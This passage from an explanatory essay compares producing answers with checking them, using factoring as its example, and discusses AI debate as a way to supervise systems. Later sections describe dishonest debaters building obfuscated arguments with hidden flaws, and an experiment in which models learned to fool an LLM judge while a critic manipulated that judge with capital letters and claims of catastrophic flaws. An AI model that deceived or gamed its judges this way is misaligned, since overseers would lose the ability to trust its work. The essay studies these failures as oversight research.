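| A step-by-step plan from GPT-5.4, written without the answer | 60% | 54% | 56% |
| A key idea from GPT-5.4, written without the answer | 64% | 61% | 65% |
| The reviewed key idea, written with the answer | 72% | 69% | 79% |

Ideas that GPT-5.4 wrote without seeing the answer produced roughly half to two-thirds of the full gain, so leaked answers can't explain all of it. The models could often carry out a solution once they were given an idea they hadn't found themselves.

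This experiment measures solving with a hint rather than checking. Another part of it comes closer to comparing finding with recognising. Qwen3.6-27B identified the key idea 25 per cent of the time from the problem alone, and 92 per cent when also given a correct solution. But a checker doesn't know in advance whether a solution is correct, and deciding whether it is correct is often the difficult part.

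### Tasks that are harder to check than to do

When a question has only one correct answer, checking an answer can't be much harder than finding it. Anyone who can factor 8,633 can check a proposed factorisation by factoring the number themselves and comparing the two. Chandak and colleagues point out that this method fails when a question has many correct answers, because a proposed answer may differ from the checker's and still be right.

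Chandak and colleagues give the example of writing down two graphs that differ in structure. A graph is a set of points with links between some of them, and two graphs have the same structure if relabelling the points of one produces the other. Writing two different graphs is easy, since one can have four links and the other five. Showing that two given graphs differ can be much harder if they have the same number of points and links. With 20 points, there are about 2.4 quintillion possible relabellings, though there are much faster methods than trying them all. Chandak and colleagues call the problem NP-hard, but no one has proved that it is. A task with many correct answers can also be easy to check. There are infinitely many odd numbers, for example, but the last digit is enough to recognise one.

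A language model may also be a poor judge of work it can produce. Peter West and colleagues called this the "generative AI paradox" in a 2023 paper of that name. They found that models could outperform people at producing text and images but did worse on tests of understanding such work. They suggested that training a model to imitate expert work can teach it to produce that work without understanding it. They compared models with people, so their results don't show whether a given model is better at producing answers or at checking them.

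Later studies have compared how well the same model produces and recognises correct answers, with mixed results. In the experiment by Davidson and colleagues, models learned to recognise new facts before they could produce them. But after the researchers retrained them on changed versions of those facts, the models were better at producing the new answers than at rejecting the old ones. They gave the new answer to open questions but still accepted both answers as correct. The training text had never stated that the old answer was wrong.

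Chandak and colleagues found that models' scores for producing and checking answers were close on two standard benchmarks, and that smaller models were worse at checking. A model got credit for a question only if it judged every option correctly. With an independent 95 per cent chance of judging each of ten options correctly, a model would score only about 60 per cent.

### Will AI solve everything that is easy to check?

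In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), Jason Wei argued that AI will solve all tasks that are possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei reasons that training works best when a task has an objectively correct answer and a computer can check many attempts at once, quickly and accurately. Ideally, the score is also continuous, so that it shows which of two imperfect answers is better.

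Factoring meets all of these conditions except the continuous score. Wei answers this kind of objection by arguing that averaging right-or-wrong results over many problems also gives a continuous score. That works for short semiprimes, which a model sometimes factors, but we expect the average to stay at zero for 2,048-bit numbers.

Long RSA numbers are therefore a difficult case for Wei's law. Their factors are easy to check, but no public method can find them in practice at 2,048 bits. Wei can answer that the law covers only tasks that are possible to solve. With that limit, RSA numbers don't refute the law, but we also can't tell from easy checking alone whether AI will solve a task, because the search may take too long.

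Speeding up factoring software fits Wei's conditions better, because running time is a continuous score. A programmer can measure whether each change saves time, even if the program is still far too slow for a 2,048-bit key. AI systems helped with this kind of work in the record factorisations of 2026.

Wei acknowledges that some tasks are harder to check than to do. For example, it takes a sentence to propose a new diet but years to find out whether it works. People can make checking easier by preparing an answer key or a set of tests in advance. Alperen Keles, whose writing on the subject Wei recommends, points out that a computer can check whether a program passes such tests, but people choose what to test, and two people would probably choose differently. Factoring leaves almost no room for such choices. For a proof in Lean, people choose how to state the theorem, so someone still has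 to read the 13 lines that state Rousseau's result.

### Supervising AI by checking its work

If checking is easier than doing, people can delegate work to AI systems that they don't fully trust. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth objects that checking seems easier because our intuition comes from problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it will stop.

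The best reply, from the comments on the post, is that a supervisor doesn't have to judge every possible program. Someone who asks for a program that stops can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop. Another commenter gives an example closer to factoring. It is easy to make a semiprime by multiplying two primes, but hard to confirm that a long number is a semiprime. The same reply works here, because whoever made the number can supply the two primes as a certificate, and supervisors can reject work that comes without one.

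Checking is harder when the supervisor needs to know that something is absent. The first commenter argues that finding a security flaw in a program may be difficult, but confirming a correct report of one is usually easy, so AI systems can help check each other's code. Another objects that fixing every reported flaw doesn't show that none are left. Factoring is unusual here too, because a number's prime factorisation also proves which factors it doesn't have. Most software has no comparably short proof that it is free of flaws.

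### Arguments with a hidden flaw

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems defend opposing answers and break their arguments into smaller claims until a human judge can check one directly. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests with human debaters on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, which has a fatal flaw that neither side can locate.

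To build such an argument, a debater can start with a false claim, F, and a statement, A, that seems equally likely to be true or false. The debater asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these must be false, but neither debater knows which. The debater then splits each assertion in a similar way, making four, then eight, and still only one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and a judge who checks 100 of them at random has about a 10 per cent chance of finding the false one.

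Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit semiprime. The honest debater says it is composite and supports this with a primality test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says it is prime, claiming that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which. Anyone who could reliably tell, for any X, could use the answers to factor the number. Factors are easy to check, but that doesn't help in this debate because neither debater has them.

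Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater might convince the judge that factoring is much harder than finding a mistake in the proof of a primality test. Failing to find a mistake would then count for much more in the honest argument than in the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano are more concerned about their physics questions, where the honest and dishonest arguments were hard to tell apart.

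*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, suggests a way to expose the dishonest debater in the factoring case. The honest debater multiplies two secret primes and asks a fresh copy of the opponent about the result. If the copy claims that the number has no factors, the honest debater can produce them. If the copy says it doesn't know, that casts doubt on the opponent's confidence about RSA-2048, as long as the two numbers are equally hard to factor. The method requires test problems with known answers that look just like the real ones, and for some problems no one knows how to make them. The post gives the example of a proof-of-work puzzle, the kind used in cryptocurrency mining, where making a solved example is itself hard.

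*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which also uses primality testing as its example, changes the rules of debate so that one debater breaks the argument into claims and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true, without having to identify the false one. The honest side can then win without solving an intractable problem, but only if the argument doesn't depend too heavily on small errors in those estimates. Guan and Hou tried this method with language models in *When Debate Fails* and reported problems with the incentives, although they had designed the rewards to match the theory.

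A model can learn to exploit the mistakes of a fallible judge, which it can't do when a program checks its factors by multiplying them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, describes an experiment in which researchers at Google DeepMind trained models on competition mathematics, with rewards from a language model that judged their solutions. They had the correct answers, so they could also measure accuracy. The rewards kept rising, but accuracy soon peaked and then fell as the models learned to fool the judge.

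Adding an opponent that criticised each solution closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the best accuracy with the judge alone and the best accuracy with known answers. The opponent also tried to manipulate the judge with capital letters and claims of catastrophic flaws, and the researchers had to limit the length of its criticism to stop accuracy from collapsing. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that a debate between two models led to better judgements than hearing from only one, but only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.
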